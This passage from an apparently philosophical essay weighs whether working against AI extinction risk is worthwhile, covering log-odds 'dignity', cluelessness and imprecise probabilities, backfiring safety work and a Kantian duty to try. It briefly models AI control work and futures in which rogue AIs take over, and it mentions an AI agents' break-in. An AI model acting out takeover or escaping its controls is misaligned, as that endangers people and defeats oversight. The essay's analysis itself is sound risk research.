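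The factor 1 − M is Thorstad's 1 − r over a shorter period, and its effect compounds quickly. If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, a benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its value. If the risk is 2%, it keeps 36%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe the danger is greater will be less willing to invest in anything that takes a long time to produce benefits, including preventing the danger, which then grows. This would help explain why governments spend so little on prevention.

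However, the model does not include spending on prevention, so the conclusion goes beyond what the mathematics supports. Discounting applies to a benefit that people can enjoy only if humanity happens to survive, such as a pension. A safety measure changes the chance of survival, and if it works next year, its main benefit begins then. Growiec and Prettner themselves make an exception for a society that believes a particular measure would succeed.

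*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) includes spending to reduce the risk and reaches nearly the opposite result. Jones infers from the value people place on their own lives that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. The justified amount depends on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. A campaigner who persuades the public of the danger but has no credible remedy may therefore produce the impatience that Growiec and Prettner predict, though neither paper tests this on actual people.

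### The S-shaped curve

The second way pessimism weakens the reason to act is through the chance of success. If humanity has a 1% chance of survival, the odds are 1 to 99. Doubling the odds makes them 2 to 99, a probability of 1.98%. Every doubling adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds. In base 2, that amount is one bit.

Equal steps in log-odds produce very unequal changes in probability, as the table shows. The last column again counts only the 8.3 billion people now alive.

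| Chance of survival | After the odds double | Gain in percentage points | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 | 830,000 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 81 million |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.4 billion |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 41 million |

A graph of probability against log-odds is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. It is nearly flat at the bottom, steepest at 50%, and nearly flat again at the top.

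Yudkowsky used the curve in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue about a start-up that is building insecure "merchant drones", which carry money and trade goods. One character says that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. The other, a security expert, answers that hard work does not add ten percentage points to the chances of a project like this one. With great tact, she might reduce the odds against it from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, but the chance would still round to 0.0%. If a project already had a 15% chance, she thinks it would make sense to look for ways to raise it to 30% or 80%.

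Effort might multiply the odds in this way if many things all have to go right. Suppose survival requires ten independent conditions, each with an even chance of holding. The chance of all ten is about 0.1%, and someone who guarantees one condition raises it to about 0.2%. If the other nine already held, the same work would raise the chance from 50% to 100%. Nobody has shown that work on AI risk follows this pattern, and a treaty that halted development might add many percentage points at once. But the pattern explains how a person can do good work without visibly changing the outlook.

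### Death with dignity

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky applied the curve to humanity in an essay on "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and would not even put up much of a fight. He said people find it hard to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival takes it from 0% to 0%. He suggested that they aim to help humanity die with a little more dignity, which he measured in log-odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity, no matter how low the odds were.

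He wanted people to change their emotional target because they can reach the new one, since a good project earns its bit of dignity even if everyone dies. The change also reduces the temptation to exaggerate the odds, because people can see the point of their work without believing they will win. And he expected that humanity would survive, if at all, because some surprise made the problem easier than he thought. A field that had worked carefully and told the truth would be able to use that surprise. In his example, humanity has more dignity if a company's managers overrule a well-founded warning about their AI than if they never receive one, because a world with such warnings is a little closer to surviving.

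Given the date, many readers wondered how much of the essay Yudkowsky meant. Its last question asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke, and the answer, "Why, of course!", is itself a joke. The title, which presents death with dignity as his institute's new strategy, is also a joke. A colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the rest was sincere, that "0%" was loose wording, and that the institute had not given up. Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote the reply *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, says he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days.

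The essay also argues against acting as though a favourite plan will work when it probably won't. A researcher might justify this by reasoning that if the plan can't work everyone will die anyway, so only the cases in which it works matter. Yudkowsky answers that people seldom do this only once. They assume away each unwelcome fact on the same grounds, and after five such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a probability of 1 in 3,125.

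Yudkowsky adds that plans in a new and hostile field do worse than they seem likely to, and that one that looks 40% likely to succeed on first inspection has practically no chance. Such plans also use up money and goodwill that other people need, and desperate ones can do active harm. His more basic objection is that the researcher has misjudged which worlds survive. He thinks they are mostly worlds where something unpredicted went well and people who had kept an accurate picture of their situation could use it, rather than worlds where the researcher's particular assumption came true.

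### Where log-odds and lives disagree

If everyone agrees on the present chance of survival and on how each project would change it, ranking the projects by log-odds gives the same order as ranking them by expected lives, because higher odds always mean a higher probability. The two rankings can differ when the effects are uncertain.

In one reader's example, a risky project leads to a survival chance of either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability, and a safe project leads to 0.5% for certain. The risky project gives humanity a better overall chance, 0.55%. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so a person who maximized average log-odds would choose the safe project and leave humanity slightly more likely to die. If she estimated the chance of survival at 0.55% and could find out whether it was really 0.1% or 1%, she would also have a motive not to, because finding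 out would lower her average log-odds, even though it would not make anyone less safe.

The gap between scoring projects in bits and scoring them in percentage points is much larger when people don't know how likely survival is. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 50% or 0.01%. One project doubles the odds, but only in the hopeful case, and another quadruples them, but only in the desperate case. Each doubling of the odds counts as one bit, so the first project gains half a bit on average and the second gains a whole bit. But the first raises the chance of survival by an average of 8.3 percentage points, over 500 times as much as the second, which raises it by 0.015. Estimates of the danger vary so widely that few people can justify ruling out the hopeful case.

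Yudkowsky concedes in his reply to the reader that one plays for absolute probability in the long run. He treats log-odds as a guide for the short run, while the odds are low and further chances to multiply them are likely to come. He compares this to a gambler who stakes only part of her money on each bet so that she can keep betting. The comparison supports log-odds as a rule of thumb in some conditions, but it also means that the probability of survival should decide when the two measures conflict.

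### Playing to one's outs

Ladish accepts, for the sake of argument, that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should do what most improves the log-odds of survival. He calls his own strategy identical to Yudkowsky's, but he objects to the name and the mood. "Dying with dignity" makes him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, and he finds it demotivating.

His alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player looks for her "outs", the cards that could still win the game, and plays as if she will draw one. Suppose she has 20 cards left in her deck and will lose next turn unless she draws one of two particular cards. Her chance is only 10%, but she should still prepare for those two cards, because with any other draw she loses whatever she does. She is trying to win without deceiving herself about the odds.

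This looks like the reasoning Yudkowsky warned against, but it is correct in the card game. The player knows every card in her deck, so she knows that she has no other way to win and that preparing for the two cards has no downside. Several readers who replied to Ladish object that nobody has a complete list of the ways to succeed with AI. A researcher who plays to the only out he can think of may ruin others he hasn't noticed. One reader adds that doing great damage is easier than solving the problem, so a few people who wrongly conclude that a desperate plan is their only hope could do more harm than many who draw the right lesson do good.

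Ladish had anticipated part of this. He says someone without an out should look for one rather than settle for the nearest substitute. He admits he doesn't know of any, and works on things that an out would probably need. He also distinguishes assuming a comfortable falsehood from working on something that has to succeed in any case. If survival depends on several conditions, one person can reasonably work on one and leave the rest to others, even if they probably won't all be met.

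Neither slogan has much evidence behind it. Ladish is very confident only that Yudkowsky's slogan is wrong for him, and somewhat confident that his own slogan helps people like him. He mentions a leading alignment researcher who lost some motivation after hearing Yudkowsky repeatedly say that every plan would fail. Other readers found the essay a relief, or decided to start working on the problem because of it.

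### When to work hardest

The curve can also guide how to spread effort over time. Work that improves the odds by 1% adds a quarter of a percentage point when the chance of survival is 50%, but only a hundredth of a point when it is 1%. Yudkowsky says he worked hardest when he thought the chance was around 50%, knowing he was using up strength he would need later. He says he burned himself out to some degree but does not regret it. By 2022 he thought humanity was on a much flatter part of the curve, and he allowed himself to try a little less hard.

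This advice seems to overlook that early work can make later work more valuable. Starting from a chance of 0.1%, ten doublings of the odds lead to about 51%. The first doubling adds 0.1 percentage points and the last adds 17, but the last adds that much only because the other nine came before it. A person who makes the first doubling and expects nine more to follow should give it as much credit as the last. But her estimate of the chance should include the work she expects from other people, so it should have been higher than 0.1%. If 0.1% already includes that work, she expects little to follow, and her doubling adds only about 0.1 percentage points.

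An estimate of 50% can mislead in the other direction. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* uses the example of lobbying the members of a council. Lobbying is more promising if the members are undecided than if they have already decided and the campaigner doesn't know which way. She might estimate her chances at 50% in both cases. Similarly, suppose AI is equally likely to be so easy to align that humanity has a 99.9% chance of survival, or so hard that it has a 0.1% chance. The overall chance is 50%, but doubling the odds in each case adds less than a tenth of a percentage point on average, instead of the 17 points that the curve shows for 50%.

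Someone who wants to work hardest at the steepest point therefore needs to know the probability, whether the outcome is still open, and whether effort saved now will be useful later. Money can usually be saved for later, but a researcher who rests until the outlook improves may not have enough time left for the experiments she needs. The part of Yudkowsky's advice that requires no forecast is that nobody can work at full strength indefinitely, so anyone who expects a long effort has to keep some energy in reserve.

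### An old reason in new units

Measuring in log-odds does make some comparisons easier. In the discussion of Ladish's reply, one defender of the essay pointed out that two plans may both seem to leave humanity with a 0% chance, yet a person can still see that one is better. Bits give that person a way to express the difference and choose between the plans.

The value of a bit of dignity, meaning a doubling of the odds of survival, depends on the starting odds. If the chance of survival is 1%, doubling the odds saves 81 million lives in expectation. If it is one in a trillion, doubling the odds saves 0.008 of a life, and about $17 spent on mosquito nets would do as much good, at $2,000 per life saved. Both projects earn the same dignity, but counting only people alive now, only the first could justify a career. Counting enormous numbers of future people would justify the second, but that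 argument relies on the tiny probabilities of huge benefits that make Pascal's mugging so troubling.

The log-odds measure therefore changes how an existing reason to act feels, without adding a new one. It can keep a person attentive to improvements that look negligible as percentages, but whether those improvements are worth having still depends on the lives and probabilities she started with. The essay also gives a different reason. Yudkowsky writes that he is not sad his institute tried, because nobody could be sure beforehand that the problem was too hard, and he would not have wanted the Earth to die without anyone having made the attempt. This reason has little to do with the curve, since he could give it even if the attempt had not improved the odds at all.

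## When effort might make things worse

The mathematicians' institute could be worth its cost even if Gowers had greatly overestimated how much it would reduce the risk, but not if it increased the risk. High stakes can make up for doubt about the size of a benefit, but not for doubt about whether the effort helps or harms, because they enlarge the possible harm by the same factor as the possible good.

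Suppose a campaign to slow AI development could change humanity's chance of survival by anything from −0.1 to +0.2 percentage points. Counting only people now alive, that is between 8.3 million expected lives lost and 16.6 million saved. If the organizer considers every value in that range equally likely, the average is +0.05 points, or about 4.2 million lives saved. She should go ahead, even though the campaign has a one-in-three chance of doing harm.

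But she may have no grounds for treating the values as equally likely, or for any other exact weighting. Some weightings that fit her evidence put the average near +0.2, and others put it near −0.1. If she has no reason to favor one of these weightings over the others, she is left with a range of averages. She is then in the position philosophers call cluelessness, because she cannot judge, except arbitrarily, whether the act's total consequences are better or worse than the alternative's.

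### From one rescue to all its consequences

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used cluelessness as an objection to consequentialism. Consequentialists have to count all of an act's results, and nearly all of those results lie in a future that nobody can foresee. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates the problem with a story about Johann Kühberger, a director of music at Passau cathedral, who told his successor that he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys.

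Ordinary acts have large effects too. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, considers someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. The two of them delay other pedestrians by a few seconds, those people delay others, and some couple conceives a different child that night. What that child and its descendants do matters far more than the help at the crossing.

These effects almost certainly don't cancel out. If 10,000 of them are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, their sum will be about 80 units from zero on average, and for a million effects, about 800. But Greaves points out that a decision requires only their expected value. Nobody has any reason to think that helping the old lady is more likely than walking on to produce the better set of children. If the two possibilities are equally probable, the unknown effects make no difference to which choice has the higher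 expected value, and helping her is better because of the good it does.

This step relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and an unrestricted version does lead to contradictions. If someone takes a book from an unknown shelf, the probability of a red cover is one-half when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one-tenth when they are ten colours including red. Greaves calls cases as symmetrical as the road crossing "simple", and thinks the principle is still sound in them.

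In complex cases, a person has definite reasons on both sides and cannot weigh them. Mogensen discusses mosquito nets, which save children's lives. Saving them may increase the population, or it may reduce it, because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer. A larger population may produce more inventions but also do more damage to the environment. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) denies that simple and complex cases can be separated. If that is right, the problem also applies to the road crossing. Either way, existential risk work resembles the mosquito net case, because a campaigner can list specific ways publicity might lead to safety laws and specific ways it might attract investors to AI.

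Mogensen therefore uses imprecise probabilities instead of a single probability. A person with such mixed evidence can represent her beliefs by a set of probability functions, each of which is one exact way of weighing what she knows. Under the maximality rule, she prefers one act to another only if its expected value is higher on every function in the set. If the ranking differs between functions, she may choose either act.

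Mogensen applies the rule to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a seriously ill child a wish, and the Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500. The second looks clearly better on these figures, but each donation may also slightly change the probability of human extinction through its effects on population, growth and technology. Mogensen cites an estimate from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a change of a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If donating to the Against Malaria Foundation comes out worse on even one probability function in the set, an impartial donor need not prefer it. Mogensen admits he can't prove that the set must include such a function, and relies on the intuition that the evidence is too poor to exclude it.

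### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A campaigner who has listed every danger and benefit she can think of must still allow for those she has missed. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this problem unawareness. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that it makes the total effects of almost any large effort impossible to compare.

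The possibilities people have thought of are vague. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers both a universe full of paperclips and one in which the AI leaves humans 1% of the space they might have settled. The possibilities nobody has thought of yet may matter more, and people don't discover them at random. They tend to notice the ones that interest them, that their friends discuss, or that make action look worthwhile.

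His example is AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are bad. He divides the future into four kinds, in which the lasting power belongs to rogue AIs, to benevolent humans, to malevolent humans, or to something else. Suppose control work makes the rogue future two percentage points less likely, the benevolent one a point more likely, the malevolent one 0.1 points more likely, and everything else 0.9 points more likely. If the four futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the expected value of the work is

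−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If the benevolent future is worth 0.2 instead of 2, the total is −0.0122, and the control work does harm even though it reduces the danger it was meant to reduce. DiGiovanni also reverses the sign by supposing that control work raises the chance of a rogue future by half a point instead of lowering it by that much, or that it mostly makes some other bad outcome more likely.

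DiGiovanni says he made these numbers up, because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. But made-up ranges cannot show that the true ones must include harm. He quotes two philosophers who disagree with him, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which AI risk work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. At that rate, the institute's $10 million would save only 100 people, so they are ruling out even a poor result, let alone a harmful one.

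### Which assumption does the work

The table compares the campaign with doing nothing, which changes the probability of survival by zero. The evidence is the same in every row.

| Beliefs and rule | What the organizer compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One set of equal weights, highest average | +0.05 with 0 | Campaign |
| Many weightings, all must agree | −0.1 to +0.2 with 0 | Either is permissible |
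| Many weightings, best worst case | −0.1 with 0 | Do nothing |
| Many weightings, highest midpoint | +0.05 with 0 | Campaign |

The organizer is left without a verdict only if her evidence does not single out one weighting, her rule requires all the weightings to agree, and the averages range from negative to positive.

DiGiovanni's earlier essay *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) defends the first of these assumptions, arguing that rationality doesn't require determinate beliefs. An exact figure would be arbitrary, since nothing in the evidence favours +0.05 over +0.04 or −0.03. But Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that people who respond to a lack of evidence by spreading their probability over the whole range from 0 to 1 could, in some cases, never learn from experience. The organizer's beliefs need not be that vague.

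The agreement requirement has a known flaw. Suppose a person's probability of rain ranges from 10% to 80%. One bet pays her $15 if it stays dry and costs her $10 if it rains. A second pays her $15 if it rains and costs her $10 if it stays dry. If she takes both, she is certain to gain $5. But each bet has a negative expected value on some of her probabilities, so she may turn down both under the maximality rule. Mogensen accepts that this counts against the rule but thinks its rivals are no better overall. Under the rule in the third row, for instance, people must act as if the most pessimistic estimate were true.

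The EA Forum's August 2026 competition for the best reply to DiGiovanni drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). One entry, Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that the line between understanding a problem well enough to trust a best guess and understanding it too poorly is unclear. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, draws the line where the verdict starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. That test is reasonable, but people can apply it to the same campaign and disagree about the result, which depends largely on how plausible it is that a serious effort to reduce the danger would increase it.

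### How safety work could backfire

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. If he is right, Yudkowsky's early warnings about AI helped cause the race that Yudkowsky now wants to stop.

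Altman's remark is weak evidence for such a large claim. He had an obvious interest in teasing a critic, and he didn't say when others would have founded such companies if Yudkowsky had kept quiet. The same warnings also created much of the field of AI safety. Still, a founder of one of the leading AI companies described a specific way a warning could do harm, and probably few of the people who gave the early warnings planned for it.

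DiGiovanni suggests other ways control research might do harm. It might make AI companies complacent about systems with bad goals, or help them build more capable systems sooner. It might also draw people away from work that would have done more good, or change the race between countries in a way that leads to a war with new weapons. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these is.

Some philosophers argue that safety work can be dangerous even if it performs as designed, because it postpones failure until the systems can do more damage. For example, a badly protected AI might break down next year and kill a million people, after which governments would ban the technology for good. Better safeguards would prevent that breakdown, but the company would then keep building, and ten years later a far stronger system could kill everyone. For the safeguards to save lives on average, they would need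 a more than 99.98% chance of preventing the second disaster too.

This example depends almost entirely on the ban. If the companies would rebuild and carry on after the first disaster, humanity would face the second one either way, and safeguards that prevent the first would save a million people. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face alarmed the public but didn't stop the industry, so a ban after an early failure is far from certain. The argument has most force against safeguards that hide a fault in weak systems but leave it in strong ones, and little against research that would also make the strong systems safe.

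A person could also prevent extinction and regret it if the future turns out badly. Cruel people might govern it, or a civilization spread across many planets might contain more suffering than happiness. DiGiovanni adds that if nobody from Earth settles space, an alien civilization might settle it instead, and nobody knows whether it would do better. This doubt is why he reduces the benevolent future's value from 2 to 0.2.

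Someone who counts only people now alive can put most of that doubt aside, because extinction in the next decade would be a disaster for nearly all of them, whatever life is like in the year 3000. But she can no longer count the billions of future lives that made very small changes in probability seem worthwhile. She also still has to worry that her campaign might speed up the race, which would endanger the people she does count.

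### Whether the unknown effects can be ignored

The simplest reply is that unknown effects could go either way, so we should treat them as cancelling out in expectation. DiGiovanni attributes versions of this reply to MacAskill and Soares. He answers that discovering one effect changes what we should expect of the others. Suppose a campaigner assumes the unknown effects of publicity cancel out, then learns that publicity has recruited the founders of AI companies. She now has some reason to suspect that it has other bad effects, but she doesn't know how strong that reason is.

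She could lower her estimate slightly and carry on, as someone with precise probabilities would, but she can no longer justify the estimate by symmetry. Assuming that unknown effects cancel out works for helping the old lady at the crossing, where nobody has a reason to expect those effects to be good or bad, but it works less well for a strategy whose results have surprised its supporters before.

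The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks the argument for cluelessness must go wrong somewhere. In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, he points out that the argument's conclusion applies to every pair of acts, including starting a nuclear war and not starting one. He is more confident that starting the war is worse than he is that all the premises are true. He recommends fallibilism, which means using one's best judgement while accepting that it may be mistaken.

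A reader replied to Richard Chappell by imagining an "Anti-Richard" who thinks nuclear war would be good on balance, because humanity might survive it and be more peaceful afterwards. The reader asked why anyone should trust Chappell more. Chappell answered that no neutral procedure can settle this, just as none can refute someone who doubts that the past is any guide to the future, so people have to judge for themselves which claims are more credible. That is a fair answer for nuclear war, but being sure about an extreme case doesn't help much in judging a campaign that well-informed people disagree about.

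Chappell also separates cluelessness from ordinary difficulty. More investigation may bring us closer to answering a hard question, but under strict cluelessness, as he defines it, nobody could realistically form a reasonable expectation however carefully they looked. This definition makes his opponents' claim stronger than it has to be. An organizer who must decide this month has the same problem if she can't form a reasonable expectation from the evidence she has now, even if a better study in five years would let her form one.

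His positive argument is that completely unknown effects count neither for nor against an act, so the known reasons decide the matter. He supports it with an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. A person can't rank a holiday in the Alps against one at the beach, even if $20 is added to either. The tickets for the two holidays are in separate closed bags, and she doesn't know which is in which, but the bag on the right also contains $20. She should take that bag, even though she knows she will have no preference between the two once they are open. Saving a life today is like the $20, a known benefit added to effects that no one can compare in advance.

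The comparison works when the two bags are otherwise alike. A campaign against AI development may change what is in the bag, because choosing to campaign also means choosing the campaign's effect on the race. Chappell accepts that the argument is less straightforward when people see several considerations and don't know how to weigh them, and says that they then have to make a judgement call.

He also proposes that acts with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good effects in the long run. This is plausible for acts that save lives or give people more control over their lives. It supports the mosquito nets more than the campaign, because the nets' visible effect is that children survive. The campaign's visible effects are newspaper articles and meetings with legislators, and whether those are good depends on the prediction that is in doubt.

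### Deciding only on the effects one can judge

Ville Kokko's entry, *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, makes it a rule to ignore the unknown effects. Kokko says that effects beyond a certain horizon matter, but nobody can use them as reasons, so a rational person decides based on the effects inside it. He compares this with trusting that nature is regular. Nobody can prove that it is, but if it isn't, no other method of learning about the world would work either.

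DiGiovanni had already objected that people can divide up an act's effects in many ways. A donor might say she is confident that the nets save lives and clueless about everything else, which favours the nets. She could as easily say she is confident that the donation makes some wonderful distant future slightly less likely and clueless about everything else, which counts against them. Kokko answers that this second effect fails his test, because nobody can attach a meaningful probability to it. This seems right for such a contrived future, but for many real effects the horizon will be as hard to locate as Buhler's line.

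An essay that shared second prize proposes considering an act's effects on each person separately. The decision-maker asks whether the act is better for each person and counts only those for whom the answer is clear. Aldred and Tremlett report one judge's worry that this may still give no guidance, since a donation will be good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

Rules of this kind usually favour helping people soon, as DiGiovanni notes. They don't exclude work on AI, since extinction within ten years would also be soon. But if the organizer can't tell whether her campaign makes that extinction more or less likely, the rules require her to ignore its effect on extinction, which was her reason for campaigning. She may then have only effects such as the cost of the hall and the audience's enjoyment to compare.

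### Options that do well enough

Analysts who plan for droughts and floods use robust satisficing when they don't trust any single forecast. They choose an option that does well enough across many models of the future, even if another has a higher average. Suppose a public campaign changes the chance of survival by +0.2 points if its warnings lead to laws, by −0.1 if they intensify the AI race, and by zero if nobody listens. Private safety checks for AI companies change it by +0.03, +0.02 and +0.01 in the same three cases. With equal weights, the campaign has the higher average, 0.033 against 0.02. But if a gain of at least 0.01 points is good enough, the checks succeed in all three cases and the campaign in only one.

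The choice depends on where "good enough" begins. If it begins at +0.05, the checks never succeed and the method picks the campaign. The choice also depends on the list of models, and nobody can test an option against a possibility that nobody has thought of. In a fourth model, for instance, the checks might do harm by making the companies complacent. DiGiovanni makes a related objection, that anyone who uses a rule of thumb must explain why following it should lead to better total consequences.

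Robust satisficing is still useful against known dangers. The organizer can use it to look for versions of her work that are less likely to backfire, such as reporting a dangerous fault to the company that can repair it before describing it in public. It can't guarantee that any version is better than doing nothing.

Elliott Thornley, who won the competition, showed that tossing a coin to choose between two risky acts can be clearly better than a safe act, even when neither risky act is clearly better on its own. Michael St. Jules had similarly argued that a portfolio of efforts can be clearly better than doing nothing, even when no single effort in it is. Suppose a public campaign adds 0.2 points if publicity slows the race and subtracts 0.1 if publicity speeds it up, while a quiet effort to calm the race subtracts 0.1 in the first case and adds 0.2 in the second. If the probability that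 publicity slows the race is p, the campaign's expected effect is 0.3p − 0.1 and the quiet effort's is 0.2 − 0.3p. Either could be negative, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected effect of +0.05, whatever p is. This matches the average in the first row of the table, but doesn't require choosing how to weight the evidence.

The trick works because the two efforts fail in opposite circumstances. Unknown dangers don't reliably offset each other in this way, and both efforts might share one. Thornley goes further and advises people to choose an act that is the single best on at least one reasonable set of probabilities. Aldred and Tremlett quote a judge who thinks this gives an act very little support. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one set of probabilities and terrible on another, where leaving to campaign for a pause would be better.

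Magnus Vinding, who also shared second prize, objects that the maximality rule is all-or-nothing. It gives no verdict on an act whose expected effect ranges from slightly bad to extremely good, just as it gives none on an act that ranges from extremely bad to slightly good. He suggests measuring how much better one act is than another by dividing the distance between the midpoints of their ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Comparing the campaign with doing nothing gives 0.05/0.15, or one-third of the way to a clear preference. If the lower end of the campaign's range were −0.2, the result would be zero. As one judge objected, nobody knows the ends of the range well enough to rely on this calculation.

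The judges, who included both Mogensen and DiGiovanni, withheld a special prize of up to $50,000 and said the essays had not significantly changed their minds. But neither Mogensen nor DiGiovanni has shown that every reasonable view of an effort must include the possibility that it does harm on average. So the organizer still has an outcome-based reason to act if she has specific evidence that her work makes things better and has looked seriously for ways it might not. If she has no such evidence and hasn't looked, the size of the danger can't show whether her work helps or harms.

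### Telling which act is an attempt to help

DiGiovanni limits his conclusion to reasons that come from adding up consequences for everyone. He says rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people who are clueless about the total consequences. An organizer who is forbidden to lie knows she must not exaggerate the danger, whatever the effect might be.

A duty to try to fix a serious problem may depend partly on the facts. Suppose the missing climber is lying under an unstable slope, and the rescuers' footsteps could bring the snow down on her. If they think that searching is more likely to reach her than to bury her, going out is an attempt to save her. If they have no idea which is more likely, staying in the hut is as much an attempt to save her as going out. They may want to save her just as much, but that doesn't settle whether they should search or stay.

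Coxon was in a milder version of their position when Soares advised him to organize his coworkers. Coxon resigned instead. Both men had some idea of what each step might achieve. If Coxon had been unable to tell whether resigning, organizing or keeping quiet would make extinction less likely, which would a duty to try have required?

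## A duty to attempt a fix

A duty to try could not have determined which of the three steps Coxon should take. It requires a person to aim at making extinction less likely, and if he had no idea which step would do that, none of them would have counted as an attempt. The duty could still have required him to spend the day or two he had trying to find out. It therefore depends on some facts about the situation, but on fewer than an expected value calculation does.

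The argument for such a duty has four premises.

1. There is a grave problem.
2. A particular person is in a position to act on it.
3. Nobody can show that acting would be futile.
4. Anyone in a position to act on a grave problem must make a serious attempt to fix it, unless someone can show that the attempt would be futile.

It follows that this person must make a serious attempt. Only the fourth premise is a moral claim. None of the premises includes a probability of success or a number of lives, which is why the argument appeals to someone who cannot estimate either.

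### What the premises need

A problem can be grave before anyone knows how bad it is. If a climber's car is still at the foot of the mountain after three nights, the rescue team has a grave problem, even though she may be safe in a hut on the other side. Without evidence like the car, the mere possibility that someone is up there would not be enough. An alien invasion would be grave, and nobody can rule one out, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments need not prepare for it. The first premise therefore needs evidence that the danger is real, but not an agreed figure for how great it is. Gowers, who doesn't know how worried he ought to be, could accept that premise.

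To be in a position to act, a person needs to be able to do something that bears on the problem, and to know about the problem and what they can do, or be able to find out. A guide staying at the foot of the mountain is in that position, and a guide on holiday abroad can perhaps telephone with advice about the route.

The third premise is far too weak. Nobody can prove that a letter to a randomly chosen stranger won't lead to an AI treaty, but nobody has a duty to write such a letter, which might equally lead to a war. For the argument to work, the act must be able to help in some identifiable way, and the person must have better grounds for expecting it to help than to harm. The rescuers below the unstable slope don't meet the second condition, because they can't tell whether their footsteps will bury the climber.

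The fourth premise requires a serious attempt. A team leader has to take the route he thinks most likely to reach her, and change it when he learns something new. He has not made a serious attempt if he only walks to the first gully and back so that nobody can criticize him.

A duty to try also differs from an ordinary reason to try. Gardner (2004), in *The Wrongdoing that Gets Results*, adopts the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account, on which a duty applies to a person whatever he wants and excludes at least some of the reasons against doing it. A volunteer with a duty to search can't stay behind just because he would rather sleep or his boots are new, but he may if the risk of an avalanche is too high. How much a duty to try can demand of someone is a separate question.

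### Kant on doubts about success

Immanuel Kant defended something like the last two premises in a 1793 essay on the saying that something may be true in theory but useless in practice. He was answering his late friend Moses Mendelssohn, who had written that individuals make moral progress but humanity as a whole does not, because it takes a few steps forward and then slides back twice as fast. Kant replied that everyone belongs to a series of generations and has a duty to influence the later ones for the better.

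Kant conceded that history gives many reasons to doubt whether the attempt will work. But in the passage that opens Chignell's *Inefficacy, Despair, and Difference-Making*, he says that until the doubts become certain, he cannot exchange his duty for the prudent rule "not to attempt the undoable". He explains the difference with terms from the law of debt. The duty is *liquidum*, like a debt that nobody disputes, and its futility is *illiquidum*, like a claim that a court has yet to decide. Similarly, a tenant can't withhold rent just because a court might later find that the landlord owes him more.

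The argument can be set out like this:

1. Each person has a duty to help make later generations better.
2. That duty lapses only if success is certainly impossible.
3. Past failures make success doubtful, but not certainly impossible.
4. So the duty stands, and anyone acting on it may assume that success is possible.

To support the third step, Kant says that past failure doesn't justify giving up even a technical aim such as travel by balloon. The example was well chosen, since people had first flown in balloons only ten years earlier.

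The weak point in Kant's argument is his claim that the duty is certain while its futility is only possible. Earlier in the essay, he says that nobody could have a duty to aim at an effect that was not possible in experience. If that is right, the duty exists only if success is possible, so the duty is at least as uncertain as the possibility of success. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that humanity can improve should be at most 60% confident that he has a duty to improve it.

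Kant reasons in the other direction. He is sure of the duty, so he assumes that success is possible. But a rescue leader's conviction that he must bring a climber down alive doesn't show that she is alive. If he doesn't know whether she is alive, he doesn't know whether he has that duty.

He can be sure of a different duty, to search for her. This duty requires only that she may be alive, and someone who merely doubts that she is alive already accepts that she may be. Kant's distinction between a duty that is certain and a futility that is uncertain therefore works for a duty to try but not for a duty to succeed. Kant's wording, about influencing later generations "so that" they become better, seems to include success in the duty.

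Even a duty to try should end before failure is certain. After a month of winter storms, the chance that the climber is alive might be one in ten million, but under Kant's rule the team would still have to search every morning until someone found her body. Real teams stop before then, but if the rule is changed to let them stop when the chance is too small, someone has to set a threshold, which the argument was meant to avoid.

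Kant's rule is more convincing as a rule about the burden of proof. A volunteer who would rather stay in bed has a motive to believe that the search is useless, so he should have to give good evidence that it is. The same applies to an AI company whose managers say that a treaty could never work.

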